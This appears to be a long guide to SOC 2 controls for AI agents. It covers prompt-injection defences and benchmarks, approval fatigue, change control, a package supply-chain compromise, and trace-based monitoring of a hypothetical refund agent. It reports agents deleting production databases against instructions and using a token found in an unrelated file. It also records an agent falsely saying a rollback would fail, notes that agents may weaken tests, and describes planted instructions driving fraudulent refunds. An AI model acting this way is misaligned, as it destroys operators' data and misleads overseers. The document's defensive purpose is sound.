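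Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed legitimate tasks at about the same rate with Progent as without it, in tests that automatically approved every request for wider permissions. Handwritten rules reduced the attack rate on ASB to zero.

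CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, changes the agent's design. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each value, and checks before each tool call whether that call may use values from those sources. Text in an email can then supply information to the program but can't add steps to it.

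Other groups have since tested both systems and got less favourable results. Xu and colleagues ran them on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 small enough to run on modest hardware. The table gives averages over the 15 models. DRIFT and IPIGuard are other systems in which the agent's own model writes a plan that code enforces.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
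|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 3.12% | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 1.54% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0.00% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack but lost more than half of the tasks that the undefended agents completed. Many of its programs failed to run, including 68% for one model. Progent lost fewer tasks, but its policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Xu and colleagues trace both failures to having the agent's own model write the policy or program. A mistake in a policy may let an attack through, and a mistake in a program makes the task fail. Larger models did not reliably write better policies or programs. CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, instead derives the policy from the tool definitions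 by fixed rules. Its perfect score needs independent confirmation, and it still completes far fewer tasks than an undefended agent.

Results also depend on the benchmark. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's reduction in completed tasks on AgentDojo "comparatively modest". *ActGuard* (2026) found that on the AgentDyn benchmark, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, while the undefended agent completed 35.36% of tasks and 51.07% of attacks on it succeeded. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested Progent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured attack rates of 1.5% and 3.6% in two settings. When *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that type shell commands, neither clearly reduced attacks, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models. *INFUSE* limits that finding to its own adaptations, and shell commands are especially hard to restrict because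 one tool can do almost anything.

The extra processing costs money too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. If the support agent's costs increased in proportion, they would rise from $800 to about $2,200 a day.

Most of these experiments test attacks that give the agent a new task. A customer who wants a bigger refund doesn't need to give it one, because the agent is already considering a refund. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 such cases in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one, a buyer in a dispute submits evidence citing a false policy to claim $1,074.99, when the order record supports $899.99. The agent uses the right tool for the right customer and gets only the amount wrong. With a defence that enforced tool policies, 15.4% of such attacks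 succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 17.0% that succeeded without any defence.

The support agent's $100 cap limits the damage from a false claim but doesn't detect one. A stronger rule would have the refund tool calculate the amount from the payment record, so that nothing in the ticket could raise it. Zhang and colleagues' version of CaMeL similarly requires amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields.

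Much of the research also assumes a trusted user whose request defines the task, but the support agent takes requests from customers, who may be attackers. If a model wrote a new policy for each ticket from the ticket's text, a dishonest customer could influence the rules. A policy based on where text comes from has a similar problem. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that flags a violation when an agent reads unfiltered text, such as a Wikipedia page, and then tries to record health data or book an appointment. Every run of the support agent starts with unfiltered text, so the same rule would block every refund.

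For an agent with six tools and one kind of work, a policy that people write once and review is therefore the better choice. It avoids the mistakes that Xu and colleagues found in model-written policies, and an auditor can read it. It can still be incomplete, as the refund rule is. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees likewise depend on its rules being correct and complete.

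### Test systems, production systems and two deletions

An agent that builds or repairs software needs freedom to experiment, so it should work on a copy of the system that no customer depends on. Two companies lost live data because their agents could reach the production system during development tasks.

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin's company SaaStr. Lemkin's post, quoted in SFist (2025), says this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to production data during development sessions, and the company hadn't realised that its preview and development versions used the same database. Eleven warnings in capital letters did not stop the agent from changing code during the freeze.

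Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion should never be possible, and the company began automatically separating development and production databases. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. An agent's account of an incident is therefore poor evidence of whether data can be recovered.

The second deletion, in April 2026, hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential mismatch while working in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a token it found in an unrelated file. The token had been created to manage web domains, but it could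 also delete production data. One request deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

PocketOS's instructions to the agent prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested. The agent later listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this list a confession, but a model can explain an action convincingly without any access to what caused it. The list does show that the model was given the rule and that the rule didn't prevent the call.

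Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that each one in effect gave full access. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that the steps for creating one didn't make this choice obvious. Both agree that this token gave access to the whole account. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss. But limiting a token to one environment doesn't restrict what it can do there, so a token created to manage domains in production might still have been able to delete the database. Crane asks for tokens that also limit which operations they allow.

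Tom's Hardware confirms that Railway recovered the data. Railway also changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did.

Both cases are access failures under CC6.1 and CC6.3, and ordinary controls would have stopped them. Test and production systems need separate credentials. A machine where a coding agent works should hold no production token in any file, and backups should require a credential that the agent doesn't have. The company can test a copy of the support agent on made-up tickets, with a refund tool connected to the payment provider's test mode.

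### Approval by a person

For actions that can't be undone, a company may require a person to approve each call before the software makes it. The agent must not be able to give the approval itself. If the approval is a button on a web page and the agent controls the browser, the agent could press it. Crane suggests confirming through a separate channel, such as a text message.

Approval works badly when people have to give it all day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" often enough stop reading what they approve. The company's figures from August 2026 support this. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of these are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval,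 which suggests that they look more closely when there is something to judge.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

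Anthropic sells the product and designed the study to compare it with manual approval. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. But their catch rate was 13.6%, so even if it were three times higher at work, they would miss most dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and in separate tests with attacks from Apollo Research, a safety firm, it missed 7% even after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

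The same arithmetic applies to refunds. If a person had to approve all 300 of the support agent's daily refunds in an eight-hour day, a request would arrive every 96 seconds, and the approver would reach the fiftieth in 80 minutes. Refunds are different work from coding commands, but careful judgement is unlikely at that pace. This is a reason to let the agent issue small refunds alone and leave larger ones to staff, who should see the payment, the ticket and the customer's earlier refunds together.

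Shi and colleagues' results support keeping the number of approvals small. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval because they widened the agent's permissions, and no attack succeeded with a human reviewer. But the test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow unrestricted money transfers, so the result doesn't account for approval fatigue.

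A delay can sometimes replace approval. After Railway's change, a mistaken deletion can be reversed within two days, so a person no longer has to catch it beforehand. The software company could likewise hold each refund for a few hours before paying it, as long as someone checks the held refunds during that time.

### Access reviews and removal

An agent's permissions tend to grow, for example when an engineer gives it another tool to clear a backlog and doesn't take it away afterwards. According to Anthropic's data, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules by June 2026 that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. For 5% of users the rules covered any command, and another 43% had rules for tools such as the Python interpreter, which can do nearly as much. These rules sit in developers'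 own settings files, so a company's normal list of accounts and roles won't show them.

In the example, the head of support reviews the agent's access every quarter. An engineer exports the actual permissions from each system, because a list typed from memory would show only what people believe the agent can access. The head of support compares the permissions with the policy and the agent's recent tool calls, and removes any that the policy doesn't include or the agent hasn't used recently. The record should include the reviewer, the date, any permissions changed and the reason for keeping any doubtful ones.

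The NHI Mgmt Group, which writes about the identities of software and machines, argues that periodic reviews depend on access staying stable long enough for people to govern it, and that the decisive controls for agents are those applied when a company issues a credential and when the agent uses it. This is partly right, because a quarterly review can't stop an agent that needs only nine seconds to delete a database. But a check on each call won't reveal a token left in a file after its project has ended. A review that covers stored tokens could, and might well have found the one at PocketOS.

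When the company retires an agent, it has to remove the agent's main credential and any registrations with outside tool servers, standing approvals in settings files and copies of tokens on test machines. The owner should then try to use each one to confirm that it no longer works, since a credential can keep working after its inventory entry is deleted.

A review that only compares permissions with the policy will miss any mistake in the policy. The support agent's refund permission would pass every quarter because the policy and the tool both set a limit of $100 per refund. To find the gap in the policy, the head of support would have to calculate the most the agent could pay out in a day using all its permissions.

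## How are changes to the model, the prompts and the suppliers controlled?

An agent's behaviour can change even when its permissions stay the same, because someone reworded its prompt or the provider replaced its model. Under CC8.1, the company authorises, tests and approves such changes before they take effect. This is harder for an agent than for a billing job because much of what shapes an agent's behaviour doesn't look like software, its answers vary from run to run, and suppliers make some of the changes.

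### What counts as a change

CC8.1 covers changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures, which is broad enough to include the text an agent reads. For the support agent, the list has six items.

| Item | Example of a change | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Moving to the provider's newer model | Full change process, with the whole test set |
| System prompt | Telling the agent to offer refunds after an outage | Full change process |
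| Tool definitions | Rewording the description of the refund tool | Full change process |
| Permission policy | Raising the refund cap from $100 to $150 | Full change process, with the head of support's approval |
| Retrieval sources | Editing the help page on refunds | Full change process for pages that state refund rules; an editor's review for the rest |
| Memory | A stored note that later runs will read | Approval of the rules for what the software may store; an expiry date on each note |

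Small edits can be expensive. The model reads a tool's description to decide when to call the tool, so rewording the description could raise the share of tickets that end in a refund from 15% to 20%. That would add 100 refunds a day, worth up to $10,000, without any change to the refund cap or the code.

Nobody could approve every help page edit or stored note in this way. Someone editing a help page is usually thinking of customers and may not know that the agent reads it too. Notes are even harder to approve because the agent creates them as it runs, without anyone requesting them. The company can instead approve the rules for storing notes and make sure it can delete them all.

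The points of focus under CC8.1 in the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) include a baseline configuration, which is a record of how the system is set up. For an agent, this can be one file that lists the current version of each item in the table. If every trace includes the file's version number, staff can look up which model and prompt handled a particular ticket.

### One change, from request to rollback

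Suppose the provider has announced that it will retire the support agent's model. The company replaces it as follows:

1. An engineer opens a change request that names the new model, the reason for the change and the conditions for reversing it.
2. The head of support authorises the work.
3. The engineer prepares the change in the test copy of the support agent.
4. The software runs the test tickets and saves the results with the request.
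5. Another engineer reads the exact differences and the test results, then approves or rejects the change. The code repository blocks approval by the author.
6. The release system sends 5% of tickets, about 100 a day, to the new model for a week, then the rest.
7. If a condition for reversal occurs (say, more than 30% of the new model's tickets on any day end in a refund), the engineer on duty restores the previous baseline, including the model, prompt and tool definitions.

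Rolling back to the old model doesn't recover refunds the agent has issued or recall emails it has sent. A rollback also works only while the provider still offers the old model, so a company that switches on the last day it is available can't switch back.

The process should record who authorised, tested and implemented each change. Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details*, documentation from a compliance software vendor, lists developer access to production among the most common deficiencies under CC8.1. This deficiency can easily arise with agents, because a prompt may sit in a web console where anyone with a login can edit it. OpenAI scheduled its hosted prompts to end on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their application code. Prompts kept in code can go through the same review as the rest of the software.

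Urgent changes need a shorter process, and CC8.1 also has a point of focus for them. During an incident, the on-call engineer might approve a colleague's prompt fix after a test on 20 tickets, and the team would run the full test set the next day.

### When an agent wrote the change

An engineer who asks a coding agent for a change and then approves the result has acted as both author and approver, even though the log shows two names. Wolf & Company's rule that nobody should approve or test their own work has little effect if the agent counts as a separate author. It is safer to treat the person who instructed the agent as the author and have somebody else approve the change. The record should name the agent, the person who instructed it and the approver.

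The coding agent's credential should not let it approve changes, release them or edit the settings that enforce the review. An agent told to make a failing test pass may weaken the test, so a person must separately approve any edit to the tests.

A company with a single engineer can't separate the roles. In that case, management chooses alternative controls, as described in a point of focus under CC5.1. For example, each week the head of support could compare every release with the list of requests. This check happens after release, so it can limit but not prevent harm from a bad change.

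### Testing an agent whose answers vary

For the billing job, engineers can run last month's data through the old and new code and treat any unexplained difference as a fault. A test of the support agent has to check outcomes, such as which payment the agent refunded, how much it refunded and whether the reply stated the right facts, because two good replies to the same ticket may have almost no sentences in common. Somebody writes down the correct outcome for each test ticket beforehand.

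The tickets should stay the same across versions, since a harder batch could otherwise explain a lower score. They should also include rare but harmful cases, such as injected instructions and requests that quote another customer's number.

Developers once reduced variation between runs by lowering a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the setting as removed in the API version of 21 October 2026, which returns an error for any request that includes it. A company using that version has to measure the variation by running each ticket several times. An agent that gets a ticket right 80% of the time will usually pass a single test, so for serious cases the company might require every run to succeed.

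Running the same 200 tickets five times produces 1,000 results and costs $400 in model usage. The repeated runs measure performance on those 200 tickets more precisely but add no new kinds of ticket, so the company shouldn't treat the results as 1,000 separate tickets when it calculates the uncertainty.

The company should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. For the support agent, the change request requires the agent to handle at least 186 of 200 tickets correctly and never disclose another customer's data.

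### A worked example

In the invented deployment, the old model handled 190 of the 200 test tickets correctly and the new one handled 184, with one run per ticket. The 95% confidence intervals below use the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

| Model | Correct | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
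| Old | 190 of 200 | 95.0% | 91.0% to 97.3% |
| New | 184 of 200 | 92.0% | 87.4% to 95.0% |

The drop is 3 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a standard error for the difference of √(0.95 × 0.05/200 + 0.92 × 0.08/200), or 2.46 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from an improvement of 1.8 points to a fall of 7.8. At 2,000 tickets a day, that ranges from about 36 fewer mistakes a day to about 156 more. If the models were equally good, a gap of at least 3 points in either direction would still occur about 22% of the time.

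The two totals therefore don't show whether quality fell or held steady. A real drop of 3 points would mean 60 more mishandled tickets a day.

Results for individual tickets are more informative than totals because both models handled the same tickets. A net loss of six could mean that six tickets went from right to wrong and none improved, or that nine got worse and three got better. If the update made no difference, each changed ticket would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as six to none would then occur about 3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as nine to three about 15% of the time. A company that keeps only the totals can't tell these cases apart.

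To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 95% to 92%, the company would need a larger test, with about 1,050 tickets for each model version if it used separate samples. For each version, running the model would cost only about $420, but checking the results would take someone 35 hours at two minutes a ticket.

The new model fails because its score is below the pass mark of 186. The mark is a decision rule and doesn't prove that the model is worse. A model with a true rate of 95% would miss it about 8% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% would pass about 36% of the time. Retries make a lucky pass more likely. With three independent attempts, the 92% model would pass at least once about 74% of the time. The company should therefore record every attempt and hold back some tickets for a final test.

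If the provider is retiring the old model, rejecting the new one is only a temporary solution. The engineers can adjust the prompt, try another model or have staff handle the ticket types that failed.

### The model provider as a supplier

The points of focus under CC9.2 cover a company's vendors and those vendors' own vendors. Baker Tilly applies the supplier criteria to AI services that a company uses through an API. Whether the model provider counts as an ordinary vendor or a subservice organization, the company should set requirements for it, review it periodically and have a plan for leaving it.

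A provider's SOC 2 report can be evidence of how it restricts staff access to customers' text, separates customers' data and responds to incidents, if the report's scope includes those controls. It would not normally show whether the model handles the support company's tickets correctly or resists instructions hidden in them, which depends largely on the company's own prompt, tools and tests. The company should also check that the report covers the product it buys. If the company uses the model through a cloud reseller, it needs to review the reseller's system separately.

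Baker Tilly advises companies to track all model updates and retraining through formal change management. A customer of a hosted model can track only the versions that the provider identifies, so it should pin the version, or request a dated release by its full name. A general name, such as one ending in "latest", may point to a different model next month, and the support agent would then change without a request, a test or an approval.

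A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, down from at least six months in an older copy of its *Model Deprecations*. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on 30 November. Requests to the model fail after that date. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of the service set their own retirement dates.

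OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Safety or legal concerns can shorten these periods. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Resellers may give less notice. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* sets a standard notice period of 14 days, though the company may vary it for models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

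If a supplier gives 60 days' notice or less before shutting down a model, the company needs its test set ready before the notice arrives. It also shouldn't rely on someone reading an email to learn about the shutdown. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so a daily check could open a change request when a date appears.

Retention settings need the same attention as model versions. Suppose the software company promises to delete ticket text within 30 days of receiving it, and the provider deletes each request after 30 days. If a customer replies on day 20, the agent sends the whole ticket to the provider again, and that copy remains until day 50. The company needs a shorter retention period at the provider or a different promise. It should record the setting, restrict who can change it and check it again before turning on any new feature that stores text.

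### Tool servers that change after approval

A company may connect its agent to tools that somebody else runs. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software requests a list of tools from the tool server, with each tool's description and the inputs it needs, and passes the list to the model. The server's operator can change that list at any time. For example, if the company approved a search tool in March, the operator might add an instruction to its description in June to include the customer's account record in every search, without any change to the company's own code.

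To catch this, the company saves the approved definitions and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. Each time the software connects, it compares fingerprints, and if they differ, it blocks the tool and opens a change request. This supports the points of focus under CC6.8 and CC7.1 on detecting unauthorised changes. The fingerprint covers only the definitions, so the operator could still change what the tool does with the data it receives. The company therefore also has to limit what the agent sends.

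### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that connects applications to many model providers, and many agent frameworks depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which developers install Python software. Datadog Security Labs stresses that the attackers compromised the genuine package rather than publishing imitations with similar names.

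PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the project used Trivy in its automated build process. The attackers appear to have bypassed that process and uploaded the packages directly, so LiteLLM's public source contained no malicious code.

The added code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, the code ran when a program loaded the infected part of the package. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) reports that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run it. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, the malware was discovered because a bug made it start endless copies of a process, which crashed a machine.

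Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but tells users to check anything installed during a window of more than five hours. The security firm lilMONSTER, citing PyPI's figures, says PyPI quarantined the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. It also reports over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions of LiteLLM and a second package, Telnyx. That count includes automated builds, so it doesn't equal the number of victims. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor, a recruiting company that works with AI developers, confirmed a security incident and called itself one of thousands of affected firms.

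People who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version were at risk, as were people whose other software installed it that way. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image pins its dependencies. Pinning is therefore the control with the best evidence in this case. In an unpinned build, every new release of a dependency is a change that nobody has requested, tested or approved, which CC8.1 should prevent.

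A pin protects a company only until someone updates it. If an engineer had requested version 1.82.8 through the proper process that morning, the support agent might well have passed all its test tickets, because the code could steal credentials without changing the agent's replies. A reviewer reading the public source code would also have found nothing, but comparing that source with the published package would have exposed the added file. LiteLLM later ran this comparison on its earlier releases. Blocking unapproved web addresses could have stopped the theft from the agent's own servers, though probably not from a developer's laptop.

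Reviewing LiteLLM's paperwork under CC9.2 would have been less useful. The project held security certifications obtained through Delve, a start-up. Data Phoenix's *Mercor is the most recent victim of a cyberattack* reports that Delve has been accused of generating fake compliance data and denies it. Even a sound certificate would not have alerted customers to a package uploaded that morning.

Cloudsmith, which sells package management software, recommends that companies hold new versions for 7 to 14 days before anyone can install them. That is longer than it took to discover this attack, which was a matter of hours. But the delay also applies to urgent security fixes, and a point of focus under CC8.1, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-14 Manages Patch Changes*, calls for companies to test, approve and install patches in a timely manner. A workable rule is to hold ordinary updates for two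 weeks and let a named engineer release a security fix sooner, after comparing the package with its source.

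## How does monitoring catch an agent that is going wrong?

Even with limited permissions and controlled changes, an agent can still fail seriously. For example, a planted instruction could make the support agent issue hundreds of extra refunds. To catch this while it is happening, the company needs a record of the agent's actions and rules for when to alert a person and when to block further calls. CC7.2, the criterion on monitoring for anomalies, covers most of this work.

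### What a trace has to record

If a customer complains about a wrong refund, the payment provider's log shows the amount, the time and the credential. To find the cause, the company also needs to know which agent made the call, which version was running, which ticket it was handling and who is responsible for it, all of which a trace can record.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, lists the fields for an agent's run. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* does the same for model calls and tool calls. A span is the record of one operation, with its start and end times, and a trace consists of many spans. For one refund by the support agent, the main fields would look like this:

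| What the record should show | OpenTelemetry field | Value for one refund |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id` | The support agent's own identifier |
| Version | `gen_ai.agent.version` | The version number of the baseline configuration file |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` | The release the software asked for, and the one that answered |
| Task | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The ticket number |
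| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name` and `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | "Issue refund" and the number of the call |
| Details and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The payment, the amount and the payment provider's answer |
| Usage | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | The units of text that the model provider charges for |
| Accountable person | None | The head of support |
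| Policy decision | None | "Allowed", with the version of the permission policy |
| Approval | None | The approver's name and the time, or "not required" |

The company has to add its own fields for the last three rows. In a commentary on the conventions, TinyFish points out that they identify the software that ran but have no fields for who authorised it, whether policy permitted a call or whether a person approved it. The owner's name should be recorded when the agent acts, because ownership may change before someone investigates.

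The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry gives most of these fields the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* notes that they have moved to a separate repository. Some names have already changed, such as the field for input tokens, which used to be `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens`. If an engineer upgrades the tracing library and a spending alert still uses the old name, the alert finds no tokens and never fires. The company should treat such an upgrade as a change under CC8.1 and send a test event through every alert afterwards.

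Traces can be incomplete in two other ways. Tools often run in the company's own code, where a tracing library may not record them, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add the missing spans by hand. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save on storage. With a 10% sample, about 270 of the support agent's 300 daily refunds would have no trace. Comparing the traced refunds with the payment provider's list each day would reveal either problem, because the two counts should match.

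### Protecting the record from alteration

The loop software should write the trace, since a model's own account of what it did is unreliable. The agent's credential should give it no access to trace storage. Otherwise the agent could delete the traces, either by following an injected instruction or by accident while trying to free up disk space. The engineers who maintain the agent shouldn't be able to edit its traces either.

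Storage that accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions until a set date provides most of this protection. A hash chain adds a way to detect tampering:

1. The software computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the first entry.
2. It includes that hash in the second entry before computing the second entry's hash, and continues in the same way.
3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to a separate account that the agent's engineers can't change.

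If someone later changes a recorded refund from $95 to $15, that entry's hash no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. Someone who controlled the whole store could recompute every hash from that point on, but the result wouldn't match the copies in the separate account. The chain can't reveal an action the software never recorded, which is another reason to compare the traces with the payment provider's list.

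### Full logs and confidentiality

Tool call arguments and results are the most useful part of a trace to an investigator, but they also contain customers' names, payments and complaints. OpenTelemetry makes these fields optional and warns that they may hold sensitive information. It also advises tracing libraries not to capture instructions, user messages or model outputs unless the developer turns this on. A company that keeps the defaults might know that the agent called the refund tool at 14:02 but not which payment it refunded or the amount.

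For production systems where data volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the trace. The company can then set separate access rules and deletion dates. In the example, it keeps two records:

- A short record holds the agent, version, ticket number, tool, payment number, amount, policy decision and token counts. The company keeps it for 15 months, which covers a 12-month audit period and the auditor's work afterwards.
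- The full text of messages and tool results stays in a restricted store, where three named people can open it and the store logs each time they do.

If the company has promised to delete ticket text within 30 days of receiving it, the copy in the restricted store has to be deleted by the same date. The ticket number in the short record can be traced to a customer, so the record isn't anonymous and the privacy notice has to cover it.

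Deleting the text limits later investigations. If the company discovers in July that the agent misread tickets in April, the short record will show what it refunded but not what it had read. The company can keep text that belongs to an open incident if its contracts allow this, but that doesn't help if nobody notices the incident before the text is deleted.

### Signals that can trigger an alert

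An alert compares the agent's current activity with its normal activity, so the company first has to measure normal use. The averages below for spending, tool calls and refunds are calculated from the support agent's daily totals. The remaining figures are settings the company might choose after watching the agent for a few weeks.

| Signal | Normal | Alert | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model spend per run | $0.40 | $2 | $5 |
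| Model spend in the past hour | $33 | $50 | $100 |
| Tool calls per run | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| Tool calls per minute, all runs | 8 | 25 | 60 |
| Refunds per five minutes | 1.04 | 6 | 20 |
| Identical calls in one run | 1, or 2 after a timeout | 3 | 5 |
| Calls that the policy denies | A few a week | 3 in an hour | The policy already blocks each call |
| First use of a tool | Only after an approved change | Any other first use | The policy blocks tools that aren't on the list |
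| Unapproved destination | None | Any attempt | The network blocks it |
| Customer records read per run | 1 | Unusually long results | A second customer's record |

Call counts for each tool are more useful than overall totals. Twenty extra refunds a minute would raise the support agent's total tool calls to about 3.4 times the normal rate, but its refunds to about 97 times the normal rate.

The software detects repeated calls by comparing each call's tool name and arguments with those of earlier calls in the run. An agent that looks up the same payment five times is probably stuck. The check would miss a series of refunds on different payments, because the arguments differ each time.

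A denied call means a limit worked, but it can also be the first sign of an attack. The support agent normally has no reason to request a web address outside the help pages, so three attempts in an hour justify reading the tickets that prompted them. The company should monitor the agent's connections in the network logs as well as in the trace, because code the agent runs might open a connection without going through the loop software.

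Monitoring can also fail silently, so missing traces need an alert too. The support agent starts a ticket every 43 seconds on average. Ten minutes without a trace during a busy part of the day almost certainly means that the agent or its monitoring has stopped.

### Alerts and hard limits

An alert notifies a person, who decides what to do, whereas a hard limit is code that blocks the next call. Products that call both "budgets" can obscure this difference. TinyFish notes that an operator can use the OpenTelemetry conventions to work out what a run cost, but that the conventions provide no way to set a budget or record that one was enforced. TinyFish also cites a 2026 paper on agent telemetry in which dashboards alone prevented only 27.1% of violations.

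The hard limit on refunds belongs in the refund tool, with a counter that all runs share. If each run kept its own count, the company's total refunds could grow with the number of tickets. The tool has to check and update the counter in a single step, or two runs could both read 19 and both issue the twentieth refund. If the tool can't reach the counter, it should refuse the refund.

Spending limits are less exact because the software can calculate the full cost of a model call only after the call ends, and several calls may be in progress when the total reaches the limit. A maximum output length on each request caps how far spending can overshoot.

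A hard limit can also do harm by stopping legitimate work on an unusual day, so it needs a higher threshold than the alert. The gap gives staff time to intervene if a problem develops slowly, but a fast failure may reach the limit before anyone reads the alert.

*TrajAD* (2026) describes a second model that periodically checks the agent's steps so far and halts the run before the next step if it detects an anomaly. This can catch errors that counters don't measure, but the model may also miss a real error or halt a run that has none.

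### The refund attack at 14:00

At 14:00 a planted instruction makes the support agent issue 20 refunds a minute at $95 each, which is under the $100 cap. The company loses $1,900 a minute, or $114,000 an hour.

Detection time depends almost entirely on what the company measures. The amounts below exclude ordinary refunds and assume the attack continues until the rule fires.

| Rule | When it fires | Refunds by then | Amount paid |
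|---|---|---|---|
| 6 refunds in five minutes, checked at every refund | 18 seconds after 14:00 | 6 | $570 |
| 20 refunds in five minutes (hard limit) | 14:01 | 20 | $1,900 |
| 6 refunds in five minutes, checked every five minutes | 14:05 | 100 | $9,500 |
| Model spend above $50 in the past hour | Between 14:12 and 14:13 | 250 | $23,750 |
| Model spend above $1,200 in the day | About 20:28 | About 7,760 | About $738,000 |

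The alert in the last row fires so late because the attack adds very little to the company's model bill. A ticket costs $0.40 and takes about 6 tool calls, so each extra call costs about $0.067. The 1,200 extra calls an hour add $80 to the normal $33. By 14:00 the agent has spent about $467 of the $1,200, and the remaining $733 lasts nearly six and a half hours at $113 an hour. If the attack had started after 19:00, the daily total would have reset at midnight before the alert could fire.

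The cost per call could be higher, since the software resends all the text so far to the model in each cycle. Even if each extra call cost three times as much, the daily alert would still take about two hours and 40 minutes to trigger. An alert on model spending is worth having for other reasons, but it doesn't track the money that matters here.

Limits on single runs might not catch this attack either. If the instruction were in a help page that many runs read, the 20 refunds a minute could be spread over all incoming tickets, with about 14 extra refunds per ticket. Each run would then make about 20 tool calls, which is enough to trigger an alert but only half the hard limit of 40.

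Only the hard limit in the table stops the agent. The rolling alert fires 42 seconds earlier, but hardly anyone could read it, understand it and act in that time. With only the alert, the company would keep losing $1,900 a minute until somebody stopped the agent.

### Choosing a threshold

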